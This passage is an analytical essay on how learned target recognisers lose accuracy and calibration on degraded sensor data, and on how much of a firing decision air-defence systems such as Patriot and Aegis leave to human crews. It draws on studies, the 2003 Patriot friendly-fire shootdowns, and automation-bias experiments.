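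The same calculation can't be done for the drone that the sensors at Port Shuaiba missed, because nobody has published their detection rates. No alarm sounded before the drone hit, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The three F-15Es went down the next morning, Kuwait time, based on the hour given in CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine observed that Kuwaiti forces were on edge after the drone strike. A missed attack gives crews good reason to raise their estimate of the base rate and to give more weight to avoiding another miss, and either change makes them more willing to fire at the next silent aircraft. It is not publicly known whether that happened over Kuwait.

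## Learned target recognition on degraded sensor data

To judge how far to trust a label, a crew needs to know how often the recogniser is wrong. In Ralston's method, analysts recorded this in a table beforehand. A learned recogniser instead produces a confidence score for each image. A score of 0.95 can be read as a 95 per cent chance that the label is right only if the image resembles those that developers used to train and check the recogniser, and images from a damaged, jammed or obstructed sensor often do not.

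### From image to label and score

Consider an invented recogniser for tanks, trucks and artillery. Its network turns the pixels of an image into a few hundred numbers, called features, and then turns the features into one raw score per class. Suppose the raw scores for one image are 5 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for artillery. A function called softmax converts them into shares that add up to 1:

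share of a class = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

The recogniser gives "tank" a share of 0.94 and splits the remaining 0.06 between the other two classes. It outputs "tank" as the label and 0.94 as the confidence score.

Softmax uses only the differences between the raw scores. An image that matches no class well might produce raw scores of −5, −8 and −9, and the output would again be "tank, 0.94". The shares also add up to 1 across the classes the developers chose, so the classifier will label a bulldozer as a tank, a truck or artillery.

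A network can learn to rely on any pattern that separates the classes in its training examples, including patterns in the ground around the vehicle. If those patterns change in the field, the network can fail to recognise the same vehicle.

Even a correct type leaves open whose vehicle it is, since Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks.

### How accuracy falls on unfamiliar images

Much of the public research on military vehicle recognition uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed picture of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path. The standard test for this research is MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that the US military collected in the 1990s. Modern neural networks label about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

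Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained, which contained no vehicle. The network still named the vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Researchers had already found in 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same background and that recognisers exploit this.

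The newer ATRNet-STAR collection covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly labelled 96.8 per cent of held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. The first figure may overstate its accuracy, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates and some may have been split between the training and held-out sets.

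When Shaya blanked out the background in both training and testing, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The background had been causing some of the errors, but blanking it out recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. The background may account for more of the loss, because Shaya kept an 80-by-80-pixel square around each vehicle. The median vehicle fits in a 45-by-45 box, so about two-thirds of a typical square was still ground or radar shadow.

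A change of viewing angle also reduces accuracy. Shaya trained networks on images from one or more depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) and tested them at others. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83 to 89 per cent of the time at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. For a drone flying at a height of 3 kilometres, the depression angle changes by 30 degrees as it closes from 11 kilometres to 3. Training on more angles did not help when the total number of training images stayed the same.

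Shaya's most worrying result for military use is that filling gaps in the training images for some vehicle types made the network worse at recognising the types that still had gaps. When no type had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, the network got 22.4 per cent right. When most types had images at the test angle, accuracy on the rest fell to 9.0 per cent, because the network mistook most of them for the types with images at that angle. An army is likely to have many more images of its own vehicles than of an enemy's, so if the effect carries over, its recogniser would tend to label enemy vehicles as friendly types.

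Noise, blur and concealment change the image of the vehicle itself. Blur removes the fine edges that distinguish similar vehicles, and noise adds false ones. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) partly covered photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with grey shapes and tested how well versions of CLIP classified them. CLIP is a network trained on internet pictures and their captions, and it can match a photograph to a vehicle's name without further training. One version classified 81 per cent of the uncovered photographs correctly. When about 80 per cent of the picture was covered, its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points with six vertical bars and by 60 points with streaks of simulated rain. The bars leave some parts of the vehicle whole, such as a stretch of hull or turret, while the rain breaks up every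 part. The researchers ran each test only once, and grey streaks are a rough imitation of rain.

Switching to a different sensor can disrupt recognition as much as damage to the original one. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell apart cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels in images from the Chinese Gaofen-3 satellite, which have a resolution of about 1.5 metres. They then tested the networks on images from the European Sentinel-1, which have a resolution of about 20 metres. The network that did best on Gaofen-3 images fell from 73 to 37 per cent in balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class), where guessing would give 33 per cent. It recognised none of the fishing vessels in the Sentinel-1 images.

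Ordinary accuracy can hide such a failure. In the other direction, with training on Sentinel-1 images and testing on Gaofen-3 images, a network called Prithvi reached 64.5 per cent accuracy. It had labelled almost everything as cargo, and cargo ships make up exactly 64.5 per cent of the Gaofen-3 set. It had done little better on Sentinel-1 images, so the change of satellite was not the cause.

*TriNetra* (Bhise, 2026) tested a surveillance detector that combines a visible-light and a thermal camera. The detector's mean average precision, a measure that combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are correct, fell from 70.0 per cent on clean data to 43.6 per cent when the thermal images were corrupted. To limit the loss, the detector gave the thermal images less weight when their quality dropped. It scored 29.2 per cent when it used all the corrupted thermal data and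 25.0 per cent when it used none, so switching off a faulty sensor is not automatically the safe choice.

### When the confidence score stays high

These losses would be less dangerous if the confidence scores fell along with accuracy, but research on target recognition rarely reports whether they do. Shaya's tables give only accuracy, and van Woerden and colleagues measured how accuracy declined as they covered more of the picture, but not how confidence changed. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which describes a recent SAR network, acknowledges that the work addressed calibration only indirectly and tested mainly one kind of disturbance, the grainy noise typical of radar images.

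Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) traces the usual definition for neural networks to Guo and colleagues in 2017.

In a hypothetical example, a recogniser gives 200 contacts a score of 0.95. On clean data, 190 of the labels are right, which matches the score. After a sensor fault, another 200 contacts get 0.95, but only 140 labels are right, so the operator sees 60 errors instead of the 10 expected from the score. If all 200 were labelled "hostile", a crew that relied on the score and required a 90 per cent probability to fire would be willing to fire on all of them, although only 70 per cent were hostile.

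To measure calibration error over a whole test, researchers sort the cases into groups with similar scores. The formula, which *Socrates Loss* (2026) credits to Naeini and colleagues in 2015, is

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

After the fault, the 200 contacts scored at 0.95 have a gap of 0.25 between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the recogniser also scores 100 contacts at 0.60 and gets 45 of them right, a gap of 0.15. The calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of contacts, which is 200/300 × 0.25 + 100/300 × 0.15, or about 0.22.

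An operator can't tell from the calibration error whether a recogniser's scores are too high or too low, because the formula ignores signs. *V-ECE* (2026) presents a method that measures the two separately. A low calibration error also doesn't mean that a recogniser is good. One that gave every contact a score of 0.5 and was right half the time would have an error of zero.

Averaging can also hide a fault. Suppose a classifier labels 200 contacts from each of five cameras, all with a confidence of 0.95, and one camera has a cracked lens. It labels 760 contacts correctly from the four healthy cameras and 140 from the damaged one. Pooled accuracy is 90 per cent and the calibration error is only 0.05, but the operator watching the damaged camera sees 60 wrong labels out of 200. Testers need to report calibration separately for each sensor and each kind of fault.

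Related fields offer some evidence on how confidence scores behave. In *MUSE* (2026), a network that interprets reflected millimetre-wave radio signals was overconfident on all four datasets before correction. By contrast, *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a roadside classifier whose confidence fell on unfamiliar footage. In *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), which combines optical and radar images to map land cover, the best network's confidence stayed close to its accuracy even under cloud. This may be because radar works through cloud, and a crew that loses its only sensor would have no second source to rely on.

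Overconfidence on degraded data is therefore a serious possibility, but it does not always occur. In the ship study, Awais and colleagues left one ship type out of training and found that the softmax score was sometimes lower for the unknown ships than for the known ones and sometimes higher.

### Remedies and their costs

The table applies the main remedies to the 200 contacts that the faulty sensor produced, 60 of them with wrong labels.

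| Remedy | Possible effect on the 60 errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on simulated degradation | Corrects some of the labels | Developers have to anticipate the fault |
| Recalibration | Lowers the scores to about 0.70 but corrects no labels | Needs labelled images from the degraded sensor |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Marks images that differ from the training set | Flags some good images and misses some bad ones |
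| Abstention | Withholds labels with low scores | Leaves those contacts to the operator |
| Fusion that tolerates a lost sensor | Bases the labels on the remaining sensors | Needs a second sensor that still works |

Only training and fusion can make the recogniser itself more accurate, but training for one condition can reduce accuracy in another. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained one version of CLIP on 16 photographs of each vehicle. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy on clear photographs from 56 to 84 per cent, but lowered it from 49 to 43 per cent when simulated snow covered 30 per cent of the picture. Retraining the whole network raised accuracy on clear photographs to 93 per cent, and the retrained network was at least as accurate as the original at every level of snow. The researchers recommend adding realistic rain, masks and sliding blocks to the training images, but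 did not test this.

Simulation also has to resemble the real fault. Infrared images depend on surface temperature, which colour photographs do not record. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Heslinga (2026) converts colour images into artificial infrared ones for training, but describes realistic infrared imagery as hard to generate either this way or by simulation.

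A network can adjust itself to the images it receives in the field. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li, 2026) tested methods for doing this on corrupted everyday photographs mixed with images of unknown objects. The methods had difficulty recognising known classes while rejecting unknown ones, and they updated the network using some of the unknown objects. A military system that changed itself in this way would also no longer be the system that testers had approved.

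Recalibration requires far fewer resources. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one number, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the tank's share in the earlier example falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The classes stay in the same order, so the label does not change. In *MUSE*, temperature scaling cut calibration error by 45 to 70 per cent.

T is hard to choose. Developers fit it on labelled images held back from training. On the clean data in the invented example, 0.95 is already correct, so T is 1 and the scores do not change when the fault appears. With the fault present, a two-class recogniser would need a T of about 3.5 to turn 0.95 into the correct 0.70. If the crew kept that setting after repairing the sensor, the display would show 0.70 for labels that were right 95 per cent of the time. A crew would need a different T for each fault and some way of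 knowing which fault the sensor had. According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), most research on calibration has assumed clean data and correct labels.

Even with the right T, the operator would have 200 contacts at 0.70 and no indication of which 60 are errors or which contacts to check first.

Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs flag images that resemble none of the training data. Awais and colleagues averaged the features of each known ship type and measured how far a new image lay from the nearest average. Such a score can be judged by how often it gives a randomly chosen unknown ship a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen known one. Random scoring would give 50 per cent. For tankers in Gaofen-3 images, the distance score reached 88 per cent with the best of six networks, while the softmax score reached at most 43 per cent. For tankers in Sentinel-1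 images, the distance score reached at most 48 per cent.

Even a result of 88 per cent could mean missing about half of the unknown ships. This would happen if the distances of known and unknown ships followed two bell curves of equal width and the limit was set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of known ships. Distance scores were also poor at finding ordinary mistakes among known ships, so a crew can't use them in place of calibrated confidence.

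Bhise's detector uses a simpler check, a reliability score calculated for each thermal image from five measures of image quality. The score averaged about 0.78 on clean images and fell to 0.69 with the heaviest blur and 0.53 with the heaviest saturation. It did not fall when the thermal and visible images were misaligned. Each image can look normal by itself in that case, and only comparing them would reveal the fault.

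Fusion can help when one sensor fails and another still works, but only if the developers designed the system to handle that loss. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) explains that tightly coupled networks are built on the assumption that every sensor is always available. *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance* (2025) shows a scene in which two detectors built to use both visible and thermal images found no pedestrians when the thermal image was missing.

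Developers can prepare a network for the loss of a sensor by switching off sensors at random during training. A driving system trained this way in *MambaFusion* (2026) kept 85 per cent of its full-sensor average precision without its cameras and 67 per cent without its laser scanner. Software can easily detect the complete loss of a sensor, but plausible wrong data are harder to handle. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), moderate interference with the camera images severely reduced the performance of five networks that also used radar. The networks relied mostly on the camera, so the radar could not compensate.

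### Abstention and the operator's workload

A recogniser can abstain by giving no label when its score is below a set limit. This prevents errors only if labels that are likely to be wrong get lower scores. In the hypothetical example, a limit of 0.90 would prevent none of the 60 errors, because all of them scored 0.95.

When the score does fall, abstention moves work to the operator. The roadside classifier abstained on 2.4 per cent of minivans in familiar footage and 25.0 per cent in unfamiliar footage. Active mistakes hardly increased, and the developers reasonably concluded that the mechanism was working as intended, but the share of minivans left without a label had grown about tenfold.

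Suppose a military recogniser had the same rates and handled 300 contacts an hour. With healthy sensors, it would pass about 7 contacts an hour to the operator, or one every eight minutes. With degraded sensors, it would pass 75, or one every 48 seconds. An operator who needs a minute for each would fall 15 contacts behind every hour. If a raid doubled the traffic, the operator would receive 150 contacts an hour and leave 90 of them unexamined.

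Sensor degradation and heavy traffic are likely to occur together, since an enemy jams radars to cover an attack. The contacts that the recogniser refers to the operator are also harder than average, because it classifies the easy ones itself. The operator's review may add little if it relies on the same blurred image. Referral is more useful when the operator can check another sensor or call the pilot, but both take time.

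Designers can reduce the load by lowering the limit, but more labels will then be wrong. They can also let the recogniser give a short list instead of one label or none. Conformal prediction does this by using held-back data to set a limit so that the list contains the true label in, say, 90 per cent of cases. In *MUSE*, the lists contained the true label 89 per cent of the time and averaged 1.24 labels. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) adds a separate limit beyond which the system gives no answer. A list reading "T-62 or T-72" may be enough for the operator, since both are tanks. But the 90 per cent guarantee holds only while new images resemble the held-back ones, so a sensor fault can invalidate it without any visible sign.

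When developers choose a referral limit on clean data, they also unintentionally set how many contacts the crew will receive during a fault. Developers should measure the referral rate on degraded data and compare it with what the crew can handle. If the crew cannot keep up, neither the system nor the crew will classify the contacts at the back of the queue.

### How far public datasets resemble combat

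*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of studies on SAR target recognition still use the MSTAR dataset. The vehicles in MSTAR sit in the centre of the image on grass, most of the public images come from the same location, and most were taken at depression angles of 15 or 17 degrees. A test that changes the angle by two degrees and keeps the same field in the background is very different from battlefield conditions.

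ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues built to replace MSTAR, has more varied scenes and angles but contains only civilian vehicles. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and that the public release has about 97,000 distinct images.

Simulated images can fill some of the gaps, but the best-known set, SAMPLE, makes them look better than they are likely to be in practice. It pairs real radar images of military vehicles with simulated ones, and its creators used detailed information about the real vehicles to make the two match. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) calls such a close match unlikely in operations, where an enemy's vehicle may differ considerably from the 3D model. A crew may have added armour, stowed equipment on the hull or put a net over the turret.

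Better military data exist, but outsiders can rarely use them. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) attributes the shortage of public data to the sensitivity of radar data and the difficulty of collecting them. The European STORE project used cameras to record tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people in France and Norway, in snow and rain and sometimes partly hidden by trees. Only the project's partners can access the images, so at least no public network can have been trained on them.

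Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on STORE. The best reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Some failures were harmless, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. The detectors did poorly on small objects seen from the air, and none reached 10 per cent on them under a stricter measure. Further training on civilian drone footage raised the leading detector's precision on aerial images from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent, but lowered it on ground-level images from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent.

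Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military training images are still crucial. Their results show that civilian images are not enough, but the team did not train a detector on STORE, so the gain from doing so remains unmeasured. STORE also consists of staged recordings. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists electronic jamming and deliberate manipulation among the conditions a radar recogniser should withstand, and an enemy will choose whichever work best against it.

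The STORE test was also easier than threat classification. The researchers merged tanks, trucks, buses and cars into a single "vehicle" class so that they could use civilian training data. Even a perfect detector of this kind would leave a human operator to decide which vehicles were threats.

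## Choosing how much the machine decides

How much an operator can contribute to a threat classification depends on which steps the software takes by itself and how long the operator has to respond. Designers and commanders choose which steps to automate, but the time to respond also depends on the sensors, so a sensor fault can take away a crew's control over firing even if no one changes a setting.

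### From filtering to firing

The engineer Thomas Sheridan ranked ways of dividing work between people and computers on a ten-step scale. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report on air defence for the US Army Research Laboratory, discusses this scale. At the lowest step the computer offers no help, and at the highest it acts alone and ignores operator input. The steps at which the operator can approve or veto the computer's action are next to each other in the middle. The table lists five ways an air-defence crew might divide work with the computer.

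| What the machine does | What the person must know | How long the person has |
|---|---|---|
| Filters out tracks that look like birds, rain or noise | What the filter removes, and whether a fault is making it remove more | The whole approach, but only if the person thinks to look for something missing |
| Recommends a label | What evidence the label rests on, and which sources are down | Until someone has to decide whether to fire |
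| Recommends firing | The above, plus the rules of engagement and what else is flying nearby | Until the last useful moment to launch, minus the time it takes to launch by hand |
| Fires on approval | The above, plus exactly what the approval will set off | Until the last useful moment to launch |
| Fires unless vetoed | The above, plus the fact that the machine is in this mode | Until the machine launches, which may be sooner |

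A filter cannot fire at anyone, but if it hides a real missile, the crew has no label to question. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an Aegis function that removes tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for clutter. If a damaged radar makes a drone's track jump about as clutter does, such a filter could remove the drone from the display.

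If nobody has time to judge a track, the system fires at it under veto but not under approval, even when both use the same screen and the same evidence.

### A time budget

Suppose a missile flies straight at a battery at 300 metres a second and the radar detects it 30 kilometres away. It will arrive in 100 seconds. The software needs 20 seconds to form a track and classify it, and the interceptor needs 35 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves 45 seconds for judgement:

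time for judgement = detection range ÷ missile speed − 55 seconds

If damage to the radar cuts its detection range to 18 kilometres, the missile arrives 60 seconds after detection and the crew has 5 seconds to decide. The 40 per cent loss of range cuts the crew's time by 89 per cent, because tracking and interceptor flight take as long as before. At a detection range of 16.5 kilometres, the crew has no time. If tracks reach the screen 10 seconds late, the crew has 35 seconds with the healthy radar and none with the damaged one.

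Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read the track, compare it with another unit's picture and make one radio call. A crew with 45 seconds can do this and still have time to think. A crew with 5 seconds only has time to read the label and decide whether to approve the shot. If it approves every track labelled "missile", the battery will fire at the same tracks as it would in automatic mode, even though the records will list a human approval for every shot. If the crew refuses to approve anything it has not checked, every missile will get through.

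Even when the radar is healthy, several missiles arriving at once can cause the same problem. One operator who needs 20 seconds per check can check only two missiles in 45 seconds. If three arrive together, the third goes unchecked.

A crew may be able to gain time by firing first and checking while the interceptor is in the air. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In the example, this would give the crew up to about 35 more seconds, enough for the 20-second check even with the damaged radar. But it would use up an interceptor each time and rely on the crew to doubt a decision it had just made.

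### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an RAF Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases a person had some control over the launch.

Accounts of the Tornado shootdown disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds, but that passage is about ballistic missiles, and the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after that classification. The three figures may measure different intervals. The crew could have made a check like the one in the example in a minute, but not in 10 seconds.

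US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF's Board of Inquiry criticised the crew's rules as not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. It also thought the classification criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crew had trained on generic threats, with little practice in recognising Iraqi ones or spotting false alarms.

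The Board called the battery's operation "autonomous" because the battery had no voice and data links of its own to its headquarters, not because the missile launched by itself. The battery depended on the radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought the missing links might also explain why the battery had no Mode 1 codes for its IFF interrogator. If so, the lack of one set of communications equipment deprived the crew of both a wider picture of the airspace and a second way to query the Tornado. The lack of direct links was a reason to demand more evidence before firing, but the self-defence rules let the crew fire on the evidence it had.

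Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. This fits the British account of the Tornado incident, in which the Patriot crew decided to launch.

Before the F/A-18 shootdown, commanders had tried to prevent another mistake by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby, according to Hawley. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The commanders wanted to give people a second look at each target.

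Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker as it neared the predicted position of the missile, which did not exist, and the seeker found the F/A-18.

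The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The case suggests that the extra seconds of interceptor flight are not a reliable safeguard, because a crew that believes it has fired at a missile has little reason to reconsider.

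Hawley wrote in his earlier report that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which suggests that it was tracking the aircraft. He later wrote that it was tracking nothing. Narrower classification criteria might have helped if the first account is right, but if the second is right, the crew needed another sensor to show that nothing was there.

Both shootdowns exposed problems that went beyond the two crews. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that encrypted Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in the war and in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Board also found that Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft lacked the links and software to combine their tracks reliably. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and its closest connection, to its battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak.

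Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Hawley, who worked on the Army's review of the shootdowns, writes that developers did not fully fix this and that operator training and procedures did not account for it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested whether they could. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. In a later test of software meant to correct the problems, crews still had dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks, lost network connections and friendly-fire incidents.

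### What the 18 per cent figure measures

Hawley's report gives Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the war as 18 per cent. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The sample is so small that a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent, if the 11 engagements were independent draws from a longer series. Hawley later described them as 11 "ballistic missile engagements", which is wrong for the Tornado, one of the two aircraft.

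The figure is the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, not the chance that a friendly aircraft would be shot down. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 of them, or 0.005 per cent. This rate is only a rough measure of the danger near a battery, because some flights passed several batteries and others passed none.

Both rates describe the same two losses. They are so far apart because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could lead to shootdowns.

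### Experiments on degrees of automation

Laboratory experiments can test whether people become worse at catching an aid's mistakes as it takes over more of the work. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, they had to work out what had failed, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand until the repair was finished.

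The students were split into four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and each of the others used a different aid. The first aid gave a diagnosis. The second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions if the student approved.

All three aids improved routine work. About 100 per cent of the aided students' diagnoses were correct, compared with 91 per cent in the unaided group. Students with the third aid took 21 seconds on average to order the correct repair, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups.

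After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it, but 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

| Aid | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
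| Diagnosis, then action on approval | 5 of 14 |

The differences between the aids were not statistically significant. In this experiment, then, the danger came from having a diagnosis to follow, and leaving the student to carry out the actions did not reduce it.

Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. As a group, the 18 spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. Requiring operators to open the relevant readings before approving a diagnosis would not have prevented most of these mistakes.

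The researchers then took the aids away. Students who had used the first two aids now controlled faults better than they had at the start, probably because of practice. Those who had used the third aid did slightly worse than at the start, though the researchers call the evidence for this difference weak. In a second experiment, experiencing a failure of the aid had a stronger effect than receiving a run of correct advice.

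Manzey and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested aids for command-and-control decisions and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a single best option. Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. People using the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when it broke down completely. This seems to favour letting people veto actions over requiring their approval, but the result is hard to interpret because the groups worked under different time pressure and improved a great deal with practice.

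A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It included the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their results. The figures below are values of Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved (0.51), but manual performance after the automation broke down got worse (−0.34), and awareness of the situation declined (−0.29). Workload tended to fall, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

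The losses were most likely when an aid moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For an air-defence crew, this is the step from recommending a label to recommending that the crew fire. Johnson (2025) still cites the meta-analysis on the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform with a complex system, because they consider the behaviour of these systems essentially unpredictable. Their objection applies strongly to air defence, because the students in the capsule experiment could order another repair after a wrong one and did not think they were under missile attack. The experiments give good reason to expect that people will miss some of an aid's errors, but not to expect any particular error rate in a Patriot crew.

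### Automatic fire under heavy attack

The case for automatic fire is strongest when many missiles arrive together. Hawley, a critic of how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that such an attack could overwhelm operators who try to control each engagement. Trusting the system too little can then be as dangerous as trusting it too much. The Defense Science Board also thought heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design.

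Suppose 20 tracks meet the firing criteria at once and the crew has time to judge only two. For the other 18, the table gives the number of missiles that get through because the system does not fire and the number of friendly aircraft it fires at.

| Share of the tracks that are missiles | Approval: missiles not engaged | Veto: friendly aircraft fired at |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | About 16 | About 2 |
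| 1 in 10 | About 2 | About 16 |

Choosing a mode therefore means deciding in advance whether to fire at tracks that nobody has judged. If firing at something that isn't a missile is as bad as failing to fire at a missile, automatic fire is better for these tracks when more than half of them are missiles.

According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly every track would be hostile. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. The Army came to rely on the mode after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles automatically in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2003 used it in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

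Taking authority away from the crews can also weaken the defence. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that crews often have too little time to ask permission to engage a ballistic missile, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the order was never tested.

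Hawley's main reply to supporters of automation is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode. More time to decide helps only if the crew can recognise a wrong label. Otherwise they will approve it whether they have 5 seconds or 45.

Hawley also doubts that training can fully solve the problem, although the Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses. Operators have to stay alert through long periods when the system works correctly, then step in within seconds. The general who asked for the Army's review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to do this reliably. He adds that the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" has never been clearly defined and can mean little more in practice than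 having someone at the console.

This argument could also support giving people a smaller role, since a monitor who rarely catches mistakes adds delay and little safety. Hawley does not draw that conclusion, because the software handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly and somebody has to deal with them. Whether a human check is worth the delay therefore depends on how often such situations arise and how often a crew would recognise them. The 2003 record cannot settle this, because it shows two wrong launches but not how many more the crews prevented.

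### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer similar divisions of work, as Kahn and colleagues show by matching their modes.

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| People assign the label | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software assigns the label | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
| Software picks out threats and people fire | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
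| Software fires unless people stop it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

An Aegis crew can activate sets of rules, called "doctrines", for IFF queries, identification and clutter removal, either separately or together. The crew can also limit automatic IFF queries to a particular area. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Aegis's finer controls are useful when a sensor fails, because the crew can stop automatic identification without losing automatic queries.

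The two services also used their systems differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy preferred human decisions and had several sailors work on identifying a track, even when the system could do it alone. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact. But it added that if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Even under the Navy's more cautious approach, then, crews could infer from silence that a contact was hostile, the same inference that contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

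Relying on people did not prevent mistakes. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian vessels, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. They also write that the system identified it as a civilian aircraft. This second claim calls for caution, because a system can have correct height and transponder data without labelling the aircraft correctly, and in manual identification the crew assigns the label.

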